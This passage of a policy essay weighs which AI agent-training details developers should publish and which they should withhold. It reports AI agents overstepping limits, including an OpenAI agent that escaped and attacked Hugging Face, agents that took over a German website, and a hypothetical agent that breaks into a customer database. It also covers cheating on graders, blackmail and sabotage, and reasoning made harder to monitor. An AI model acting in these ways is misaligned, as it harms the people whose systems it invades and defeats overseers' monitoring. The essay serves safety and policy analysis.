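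OpenAI may not have known much earlier itself. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that the agent got out between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI didn't realise until Hugging Face published its post, which Fortune dates to 16 July. No reporting duty could have made OpenAI disclose the escape before it knew about it. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, makes a more lasting criticism, that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

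Other cases are mixed too:

- In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took over a German website. The public learned of it only in September. The Commission said that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The EU's Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but not for this kind, writes Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.
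- OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, and the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.
- In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*.

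OpenAI told officials about at least two of these events, so it wasn't simply hiding them. But the public heard about the German website months late, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's incidents didn't satisfy the AI Office. If companies disclose break-ins this unevenly, even though victims can discover them, they are unlikely to be more dependable about disclosing a faulty grader that nobody outside can see.

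### The risk of boilerplate

Critics of mandatory disclosure expect that lawyers would draft the answers and every company would publish the same safe paragraph. Google and OpenAI already publish training descriptions that would fit several of their models. A law requiring developers to "describe the training process" might only produce more descriptions like these.

Narrower questions would produce better answers. Suppose a law required a developer to say whether it had trained the model on cases that resemble any test whose results it publishes. An honest answer from the invented developer would be: "We trained on 10,000 scenarios like those in our blackmail test. We used nothing similar to our other audits." That answer is short, and a reader can immediately use it to discount the blackmail score and give more weight to the other audits. The developer's lawyers might first suggest "We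 take care to keep our evaluations independent of our training," but that doesn't answer the question.

Someone could also later prove a specific answer false, for instance with the company's training records, which is rarely possible with a vague one. However, narrow questions go out of date. A law written in 2023 is unlikely to have included a question about whether graders could read a model's reasoning, so a regulator would need the power to revise the list of questions. New York's regulator may have this power. Several organisations have proposed lists of specific questions.

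### Whether outsiders can use the facts

Public disclosure can work even though most people couldn't interpret a statement about graders and written reasoning, and few would try. The small number who understand it can assess it for others, just as company accounts are useful to people who never read them. For example, when Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis, its staff discussed it with the company, published their own judgement and offered to review similar documents from other developers. Journalists and customers could rely on that judgement without repeating the work.

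Specialists can also file complaints based on what they read. Gao describes three channels that the Commission has set up under the AI Act. Anyone can report a suspected violation, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can report problems confidentially. The first two are of little use to people who know nothing about how a developer works.

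A journalist might read that "a grader could read the reasoning in 8% of tasks" and report that the company had taught its model to lie. Developers could reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by also publishing what they checked afterwards, as OpenAI did, so the risk doesn't justify withholding the fact.

The more serious objection is that a company could tell a regulator instead of the public. Officials can keep secrets, demand further details and punish false answers, none of which the public can do. If the information would help an imitator, telling only a regulator is clearly better.

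But a regulator can use only what its staff have time to examine. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36. More than 30 companies received the first requests for information, so the safety team had about one person for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

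These few officials also have to think of the right questions. As of May 2026, two leading developers had accidentally let graders read their models' reasoning, and a regulator that had never heard of the problem wouldn't have asked a third developer about it. Once OpenAI published its admission, regulators, researchers and competitors knew to check for it, whereas telling only the AI Office would have warned far fewer people.

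### Readers and levels

The argument supports public disclosure mostly at level 2. Outsiders benefit from knowing what kinds of situations a developer's safety training covered, whether the developer trained on cases like those in its published tests, whether graders could read the model's reasoning, and whether the model learned to cheat. Where something went wrong, they also need a short level 3 explanation of what the developer did about it. Companies that build on the model can use the same information, along with the types of task the model practised.

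Regulators need level 3 throughout, because the effect of a fault may depend on details such as the instructions given with a task. They need levels 4 and 5 only when a safety claim depends on them. Outside assessors need level 5 to look for hidden loyalties or to judge whether graders were sound. A written summary is not a good substitute for either purpose.

None of this gives the public a claim to the full details of a training method. Knowing the learning rate or the exact mixture of tasks wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the blackmail, the sabotage or the misleading reasoning. Anyone who wants developers to publish such details needs another argument, for example that other companies could then copy methods that make models safer. Kutasov and colleagues hope that competitors will copy theirs, and they describe those methods in far more detail than a reader needs to interpret Claude's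 scores.

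## The argument for withholding training methods

Opponents of publication object mainly to disclosing detailed training methods and hints about which methods are worth looking for. They treat these as information hazards, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). His definition covers true information that causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it.

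Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form of the information. Three of the categories fit agent training:

- A data hazard comes from specific details that someone could put to use, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Settings, code and training environments, at levels 4 and 5, belong here.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A single sentence at level 1 can be enough if it reveals that something works.
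- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known ideas matter. Researchers have published thousands of papers on reinforcement learning, so a leading developer that named the three it relied on would save its readers a lot of searching without revealing anything new.

Even disclosing how much computing a model needed can create an idea hazard. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed how little computing most of that year's Claude models had needed. Competitors learned from this that a more efficient method existed, though not what it was.

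Bostrom also lists intellectual property hazards, in which a company's competitors get hold of its knowledge, and enemy hazards, in which information strengthens an adversary. A company that loses its lead suffers a real loss, but the public may gain from the competition. To justify secrecy on safety grounds, a developer has to show that publication would harm other people. The argument for this has four premises:

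1. Methods for training agents confer dangerous abilities.
2. Publication gives the methods to people who would otherwise lack them or get them later.
3. The added harm is greater than the gain to defence and science.
4. Withholding the methods works, at least for long enough to matter.

### How much ability comes from the methods

Researchers often measure progress in methods by how much computing it saves. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* describes better software as letting a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing. Kaplan argues that such progress has driven most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

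Kaplan's post also has figures that separate pretraining from later training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better, and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives a similar example from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

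Most of those gains probably came from post-training, though not all of them came from better methods. OpenAI also used far more computing on reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This helps the case for secrecy. If the final training run needs fairly little computing and the search for a good method needs a lot, publishing the method lets others skip the search.

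The danger of these abilities is easier to establish now than it was a year ago. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

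However, the attackers in these reports used models that other people had trained, and nothing suggests that they trained agents themselves. The reports are good evidence that capable agents help attackers, but much weaker evidence that training methods help them.

A training method becomes dangerous when someone uses it to make an agent that no one else controls. If attackers applied a good method to an open-weight model, no seller could monitor their use or cut off their access. They could also release the trained model for other attackers to download. The method wouldn't have to be designed for hacking, because an agent that learns to administer servers also learns how they fail. Similarly, Anthropic's model learned to guess credentials in ordinary computer-use tasks.

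Imitators could also do harm unintentionally. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that Kaplan warns intensive training can amplify misbehaviour if the scoring in even one of them is faulty. Kaplan also compared four Claude models post-trained at the same time. The larger the base model, the less the finished model misbehaved in automated audits. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 may have been better at noticing it was being tested. If the pattern holds, a group that applied a published method to a small open model without Anthropic's audits could end up with an agent that is capable but less trustworthy than Anthropic's.

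### An experiment in rediscovery

Publishing a method doesn't help a reader who would have found it anyway. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether AI can do AI research. The results are also relevant to publication because they give some idea of how hard it is to find a method.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI then compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. SDPO trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

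GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, judged generously. But it made training much slower, and the model had rerun almost identical experiments until chance gave it a better score. After the researchers corrected for both, 15% remained. Even that seems to have come from older published methods that the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, in effect nothing, according to the full report by Owen (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

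Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Claude Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the text.

The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides. Two of the best models of their time couldn't find the method on their own, and a model that knew about it got closer, as an opponent of publication would expect. But GPT-6 Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its knowledge of the paper may explain only part of the difference. And if a model given the paper still can't reproduce the result, anyone working from a level 3 description has a lot left to do. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying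 them out are both bottlenecks.

Epoch AI tested one method and a few models, which worked without human help, so the 15% is not the chance of rediscovering a method without publication. Engineers using the same models would probably get more out of the paper than the models did alone, but they might also find more without it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents make progress where success is easy to check but not yet on open-ended questions. A learning rate is easy to check, because an imitator's agent can try several and compare the scores. Publishing one may therefore save the imitator less work than publishing the reason a whole approach works.

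### Open reports and the lag of open models

Much of the know-how is already public, so a competent team can get started without OpenAI or Anthropic disclosing their methods. The Chinese developers' technical reports describe agent training at level 3 and partly at level 4. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many such methods, including a four-stage sequence for post-training and scoring by fixed rules, which keeps a model from learning to exploit another model that grades it. The commenter estimates that one published pretraining technique, the Muon optimiser, roughly doubles efficiency by itself.

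If the closed developers' unpublished methods gave them a large advantage, open-weight models should be far behind. The estimated gap varies with how researchers measure it, but it has generally been short. Epoch AI found in November 2024 that the best open models had taken 5 to 22 months to match closed models on several benchmarks. In October 2025, using its combined index instead, it put the average lag at about three months. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

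Secret methods can explain only part of a lag of a few months, because the closed developers also have more chips, money and other resources. But the lag may also understate how far ahead those developers are, because outsiders can compare only released models. According to 机器之心, the strongest model that Anthropic was using internally in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released. If new methods helped produce that jump, they would be the ones worth keeping secret, and the open reports may contain nothing like them.

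Small groups may also get less from a published method than large ones. A method that greatly helps a company with 100,000 chips might be nearly useless to a group with 100. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, reduces the computing needed compared with its predecessor sixfold at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at about 10¹⁷. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some methods bring no benefit at small scale, or even make things worse.

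But these figures come from pretraining, and the same may not be true of reinforcement learning. The faults that Ivison and colleagues found in the tests, for example, would harm the training of a small model as well as a large one, so even a small group would benefit from reading about them.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a disclosure adds beyond what would happen without it. A simple formula gives the number of additional groups that gain a dangerous ability:

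added capable groups = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *N* is the number of groups that want the ability and could pay for the training. *p*₀ is each group's chance, on average, of getting it within a certain period if the developer withholds the method, and *p*₁ is the same average if the developer publishes it.

Suppose there are 20 such groups, and publication raises each group's chance from 0.30 to 0.35. The expected number of added groups is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If open reports had already raised *p*₀ to 0.34, and publication still raised the chance to 0.35, the expected number would be only 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, even though the method is just as dangerous.

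All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. *N* is especially uncertain because it depends on what a group is trying to do. Training a model from scratch with 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming chips that rent for $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Few malicious groups other than governments could afford that. Many more could afford to post-train an open-weight model, so *N* is much larger for post-training methods than for pretraining methods.

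The calculation also depends on who publishes first. In the second case, earlier reports raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.34. If four reports contributed equally to that rise, each added 0.2 to the expected number of successful groups, and the fifth report adds the same. Each developer can correctly say that its own report made little difference, although the five reports together added one expected success. Some reports could also matter far more than an equal share. If a group has every part of a working method except one, a report that supplies the missing part could raise that group's chance of success from almost zero to almost one.

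Publication can do harm by giving groups an ability sooner, even if they would all have got it eventually. Suppose all 20 groups will get the ability within ten years whatever anyone publishes. Over that period *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1, so the formula gives zero. But if publication gives each group the ability six months sooner, they will have it for a combined 10 extra years. If a capable group has a 2% chance per year of carrying out a serious attack, publication adds 0.2 expected attacks. The formula can include this harm if it is applied to a short period, such as a year, in which *p*₁ will be higher than *p*₀.

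Delay also gives defenders time. If a hospital needs nine months to replace its old servers, it will finish in time if a capable attacker appears in twelve months, but not if one appears in six. Anthropic evidently thinks that much shorter periods matter, since in November 2026 it delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. But delay helps only if defenders use the time, and a hospital that wasn't going to replace its servers gains nothing from six more months.

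### Attackers and defenders

The harm must also be greater than the benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare them. People in computer security usually favour publishing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix, because attackers may find the flaw anyway and publication gets it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers shouldn't assume the same about their own work. They identify several factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. The last column of the table applies these factors to current methods of training agents, most of which are newer than their paper.

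| Factor | A typical software flaw | A method for training agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway | Often, since they search for flaws too | Partly, from open reports, hiring and their own experiments |
| Whether people can absorb and use it | Skilled people on both sides can, quickly | Only groups with chips, engineers and environments can |
| Whether publication brings more effort to finding a solution | Yes, above all from the maker | Yes for faulty graders, less so for misuse |
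| Whether an effective solution exists | Usually, in the form of a patch | No patch removes the ability, but ordinary security stops many attacks |
| Whether defenders can spread the solution cheaply | Often, through automatic updates | No, because each organisation has to secure itself |

By these factors, publishing agent training methods looks worse than publishing a software flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre's findings partly support this. It found that the recent attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So defenders have a solution, but many organisations have not adopted it. Publishing a better way to train agents would not speed up its adoption.

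Defenders can also get most of what they need without knowing the training method. A hospital that wants an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its network can buy access to one. An attacker can try this too, but the seller may notice and close the account. Knowing how to train their own agent is therefore more useful to the attacker than to the hospital. Withholding the method helps less when attackers can easily buy stolen access or download an open model that is nearly as good, as some already do.

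Information that is already public reduces the benefits of a new publication as well as its harms. If imitators can already learn most of what it contains from open reports, so can academics and small companies. A supporter of publication can't argue both that a recipe adds almost nothing for attackers because everyone already knows it and that publishing it would greatly benefit science.

Publishing some methods helps defenders much more than publishing others. A warning that a certain kind of test is easy to cheat on lets other developers repair their training, so more of their agents will behave as intended. It also helps them train more capable agents, since a model that cheats isn't learning the task. A malicious group could use the warning too, but its gain is probably small, while a developer that leaves the fault in place may release an unsafe product to millions of people. The balance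 is nearly reversed for a complete set of environments that train agents to break into networks. The premise that publication does more harm than good is therefore plausible for those environments but probably false for the warning.

Secrecy also has drawbacks that the five factors leave out. The nonprofit evaluator METR states its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR itself admits to great uncertainty on the subject.

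Withholding methods also leaves them in the hands of a few companies. A group that wanted to use AI to seize power would benefit from having agents that nobody else could match. People who worry mostly about this danger have a reason to want methods to spread, or at least to want several independent institutions to have them, while those who worry mostly about small malicious groups have a reason to want methods withheld. No one has measured either danger well enough to show which is larger.

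### How long a secret lasts

Engineers take methods with them when they change jobs. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in mid-2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI within weeks. A contract can stop a former employee from copying files, but it can't easily stop them from remembering what they learned, such as that partial credit didn't work. However, people who leave one leading developer mostly join another or start their own company, so job changes spread methods among well-funded companies much faster than to criminals. The spread matters more if one of those companies then publishes the methods.

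Methods can also spread through theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. Someone who steals files gets levels 4 and 5 at once. A government that can steal files from every leading developer would learn little from their published papers, so withholding publications mainly affects groups that can't steal the files.

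How quickly other developers would rediscover a secret method depends on how expensive it was to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. Under this model, a group with 1% of a leading developer's labour and 1% of its computing would make progress at 1% of the rate:

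0.01^0.55 × 0.01^0.45 = 0.01

An advance that took the leading developer a month would take the group 100 months, or more than eight years. This is surely an overestimate, because the group could build on public research and might already know from the leader's products that the advance was possible. But it illustrates how much time a publication could save a small group.

However, many useful methods have taken little computing to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each took to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the computing required has doubled every year. If post-training methods follow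 the same pattern, secrecy will protect those that take a lot of computing to develop for longer and longer, but will hardly protect the rest.

If AI agents learn to do open-ended research, a group that can rent them will need fewer skilled people to rediscover a method. The models in Epoch AI's experiment couldn't do this, but Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. A method worth hiding in 2026 might take an agent only an afternoon to find a few years later.

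Competitors can also use distillation to copy an agent's abilities without learning how it was trained. If the hypothetical developer sells access to its terminal agent, a competitor could give the agent thousands of tasks, record every command and fine-tune another model on the successful sessions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The developer can look for suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but paying customers still need to see the answers.

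In one prominent case, a training method stayed secret for about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning and didn't publish the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests, along with a detailed account of its training. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. DeepSeek said R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

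OpenAI withheld its method, but this delayed others only briefly, and announcing that the approach worked may have shortened the delay. DeepSeek's report then made a method of this kind available to everyone, including groups that couldn't have found it themselves. A developer can control only its own publications, so the value of withholding a method depends on whether the next developer to find it also withholds it.

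If secrecy is this fragile, governments could instead try to control the chips. Under Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement on AI, developers would share advances in training methods publicly. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that this was meant to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster of computers large enough to use the methods. backslashN worries that Kaplan's figures undermine the plan, since a smaller cluster would be easier to hide. Another commenter replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable ones may have needed more computing. Still, each improvement in methods lowers the amount of computing that inspectors would have to look for, so a policy of publishing everything and monitoring the chips would become harder to enforce as the published methods improved.

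## Which training details serve accountability and which help imitators

Some training details tell readers a lot about an agent's safety and tell an imitator almost nothing. For others, the reverse is true. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Does a reader need this detail to judge the developer's safety claims?
2. Would it save a competent team substantial work?
3. Could a vaguer statement give the reader enough without saving the team that work?

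A developer should publish any detail that readers need to judge a safety claim, unless it would help imitators significantly. In that case, the developer should publish a vaguer statement, and show the detail to officials or outside assessors if they can't check the claim without it. If nobody needs a detail to judge a safety claim, lawmakers have no safety reason to require its disclosure.

The details a reader needs depend on the claim they want to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that laws on training data imply protections that the required disclosures can't deliver. The paper calls this a specification gap and works out the minimum disclosure that each goal requires. The same approach suits training methods. Suppose the invented developer claims that its terminal agent doesn't tamper with software tests. A reader needs to know whether the agent did so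 during training and what the developer did about it, but not the learning rate.

How much work a detail saves imitators depends on what is already public. The marginal-risk formula counts only the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀, so disclosing a filtering rule that already appears in several open reports adds little risk. The threshold for a substantial saving is a judgement, but weeks of a team's experiments would be reasonable.

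### The terminal agent's details

The table applies the questions to ten details of the invented agent.

| Detail | What a reader could judge with it | What an imitator would gain | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing | Which laws apply | A hint of how efficient the method is | Public: whether it exceeds each legal threshold. Officials: the figure |
| Task categories | Which situations the agent has practised | Very little, though a competitor might guess the company's plans | Public |
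| Whether tasks resembled the safety tests | How much a good score means | Nothing | Public |
| Whether graders could read the written reasoning | How far to trust that reasoning | Nothing | Public, with the share of tasks |
| Cheating found in training, and the response | Whether to test for wider misbehaviour | A warning that mostly helps others repair their graders | Public: the type of cheating. Officials: the instructions that came with the tasks |
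| How the developer generated tasks | Whether the same process also produced the safety tests | Perhaps months of trial and error | Public: the answer to that question. Officials: an outline of the method |
| Filtering rules | Whether the developer discarded attempts that looked like cheating | Days, since open reports contain similar rules | Public: the answer to that question. The exact limits: no duty |
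| Why partial credit failed | Whether the agent learned to collect easy points and stop | Weeks, since it rules out a tempting approach | Officials; also the public if the released agent still does this |
| Learning rate and other settings | Almost nothing | Days for each setting, more for a full set | No duty |
| Code, environments and graders | Whether the graders were sound, and whether anyone trained in a hidden loyalty | Most of a recipe | Outside assessors, on the developer's machines |

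Filtering is on the list because selecting against the cheating that a developer can see may push a model towards cheating that is harder to see. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes this point (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). "We discarded the attempts in which the agent cheated" is therefore less reassuring than "we repaired the tests the agent had exploited", and neither statement helps an imitator much.

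To judge an agent, readers need to know how its training relates to the evidence for its safety. Most of these details are of little use to imitators, who want to know what made the training work. A recipe can therefore be quite detailed and still omit what a safety researcher needs. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a forum post that searches open-weight developers' reports for this information, finds that one four-stage account states that the model scoring harmlessness saw the written reasoning. The post found no clear answer on whether another grader in the same account did.

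Anthropic has published a training detail that serves accountability without helping imitators. It reported that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to scoring in about 8% of training episodes, all in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. From this, Redwood Research could conclude that the model's reasoning was a less reliable guide to its intentions and that Anthropic's checks were inadequate. The disclosure gave competitors no information about how to build the environments.

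A statement can also be too vague. "We put no direct pressure on the agent to hide its reasoning" could be true even if a grader had read the reasoning and scored it for clarity. "Graders could read the reasoning in 8% of tasks" is just as harmless to publish, and it can be checked against company records. If a careless developer could honestly publish the same sentence as a careful one, the sentence is too vague to meet the reader's need.

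Sometimes an assessor can use a sample instead of a vaguer description. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting what the graders received in 100 random cases would probably have caught Anthropic's error. If 8% of cases are faulty, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. A sample is much less likely to reveal a hidden loyalty. If someone had added 200 malicious tasks to the invented developer's 40,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. An assessor therefore needs more level 5 material when the fault might be rare.

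### Hard cases

An honest explanation of an incident may involve a powerful method. Suppose the invented agent breaks into a customer's database, and the developer traces the cause to a new technique. During training, a second model watched the agent and added obstacles, such as locked files, whenever the tasks became too easy. This made the agent much more capable, but it also rewarded it for getting past every obstacle, including the kind a customer would want it to respect. The developer could publish this:

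"Our training rewarded the agent for getting past access restrictions and never penalised it for doing so. We have added tasks in which the right response is to stop and ask."

Customers could then judge the risk, and other developers could check their own environments for the same fault. Only officials would need to know how the second model chose the obstacles, and only if the repair depended on it.

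OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the same difficulty. OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This matters because OpenAI has said that monitoring the reasoning would probably have caught the agent that attacked Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. Press reports suggested that the new model has a "looped transformer" design, which lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers publish measurements of changes in monitorability but show the relevant architectural details only to qualified third parties. The public could then follow the decline without learning its cause. An assessor who had seen the design could also say whether the next version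 was likely to have the same problem, without revealing to rivals how to build the model.

A developer can disclose that it trained an agent in security skills without publishing the training environments. Suppose it adds 2,000 tasks in which the agent finds a flaw in a program and repairs it. Readers need to know this, and whether the agent also scored points for exploiting flaws, because both facts affect how much it could help an attacker. The developer can state both in one sentence. Publishing the environments could help imitators even if the tasks reward only repairs. A grader often checks a repair by running the attack again, so the files would include many working attacks. Even if the real programs had all been patched long ago, an imitator could change the scoring and train an agent to attack.

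The three questions don't settle what to do with a safety technique that also makes agents more capable. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that repairing weak tests improves both safety and capability. To judge the invented developer's claims, readers need to know how many faulty tests it found and whether it fixed them, but not how it found them. The reason to publish the search method is that it could help other developers make their own agents safer, and this benefit has to be weighed against the help to imitators. For a way of finding weak tests, the benefit probably outweighs that help, as it does for a warning about them. If a technique made agents twice as capable and only slightly more honest, its developer could instead offer it privately to companies whose agents are already that capable.

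A newly discovered scaling law may interest policymakers and rivals equally. Suppose the developer finds that each doubling of the number of training tasks cuts the agent's failure rate by a fifth:

failure rate after *d* doublings = current failure rate × 0.8^*d*

If the agent now fails half the time, doubling the number of tasks three times would cut its failure rate to 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. Policymakers would want to know that failures could soon halve, and that the number of tasks matters as well as the amount of computing, which legal thresholds are based on. A rival would learn that adding 280,000 tasks was likely to be worth the cost, which would be $56 million to $560 million at the prices Barber and Denain report.

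Here the developer could publish the forecast, "we expect our next agent to fail about half as often", and give the formula only to officials. Measure 7.5 of the EU's Code already requires signatories to report such a discovery to the AI Office if it materially changes the picture of systemic risk. The forecast would still encourage rivals, but they wouldn't learn from it what to buy.

A vaguer statement isn't always enough. Kaplan's figures on computing are useful to competitors, but they are also evidence that California's threshold may be out of date. Legislators would struggle to justify a new threshold with evidence that nobody else could see.

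### Where published proposals draw the line

Several proposals omit training methods. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card summarising their tests, the results and the safeguards. It exempts start-ups and lets companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued that these documents would help policymakers decide whether to regulate further, while preserving "private sector agility". The framework would not give readers the training facts they need to judge developers' safety claims.

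Two bills in the US House of Representatives have much the same gap. The transparency report in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers nearly the same items as California's and also allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) would require more: the sources, size and composition of the training data, the computing power used, and results on standard tests. It exempts fully open-source models and allows redactions for security or public safety, but not for trade secrets. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced that the bill would cover "model training mechanisms", yet its list of required information doesn't include how a developer trained the model.

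California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group wrote in response, recommends more openness in five areas: how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once people use them. The group generally favours public disclosure because journalists, academics and other outsiders are often the first to notice harm. But it accepts that security and competition can be reasons against disclosure, and that an agency or auditor is sometimes the right audience.

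Data acquisition is the closest of those five areas to agent training, but the invented developer could cover it by stating that a language model wrote the tasks. The report's history of tobacco regulation shows the danger of accepting so little disclosure. In 1966 the US began to require cigarette packets to carry a line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The tobacco companies had lobbied for that single line instead of a stronger warning, although their own research had already confirmed much more.

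Another approach is to disclose what a developer has achieved, but not how. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047 but jointly proposed this approach in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new ability in a model, perhaps through a government institute that kept the company anonymous. The company wouldn't have to disclose proprietary details about how it attained the ability. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its safety cases (arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe), with redactions for sensitive intellectual property.

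This works well for the scaling law, since the public would learn what to expect without rivals learning how to achieve it. It works less well for a faulty grader, because a statement of principles can forbid what the training rewards. The safety case could fill this gap, but only if the developer had to include the training facts its argument depends on.

Some proposals set a standard for disclosure without specifying which details it covers. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how to apply that promise while a model is still in training. Its list includes a company's security measures, which groups will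 test the model, and how much time and support those groups will have. As written, the promise leaves each company to judge what is disproportionate, so a company that wants to say little can always claim that disclosure would do too much commercial harm.

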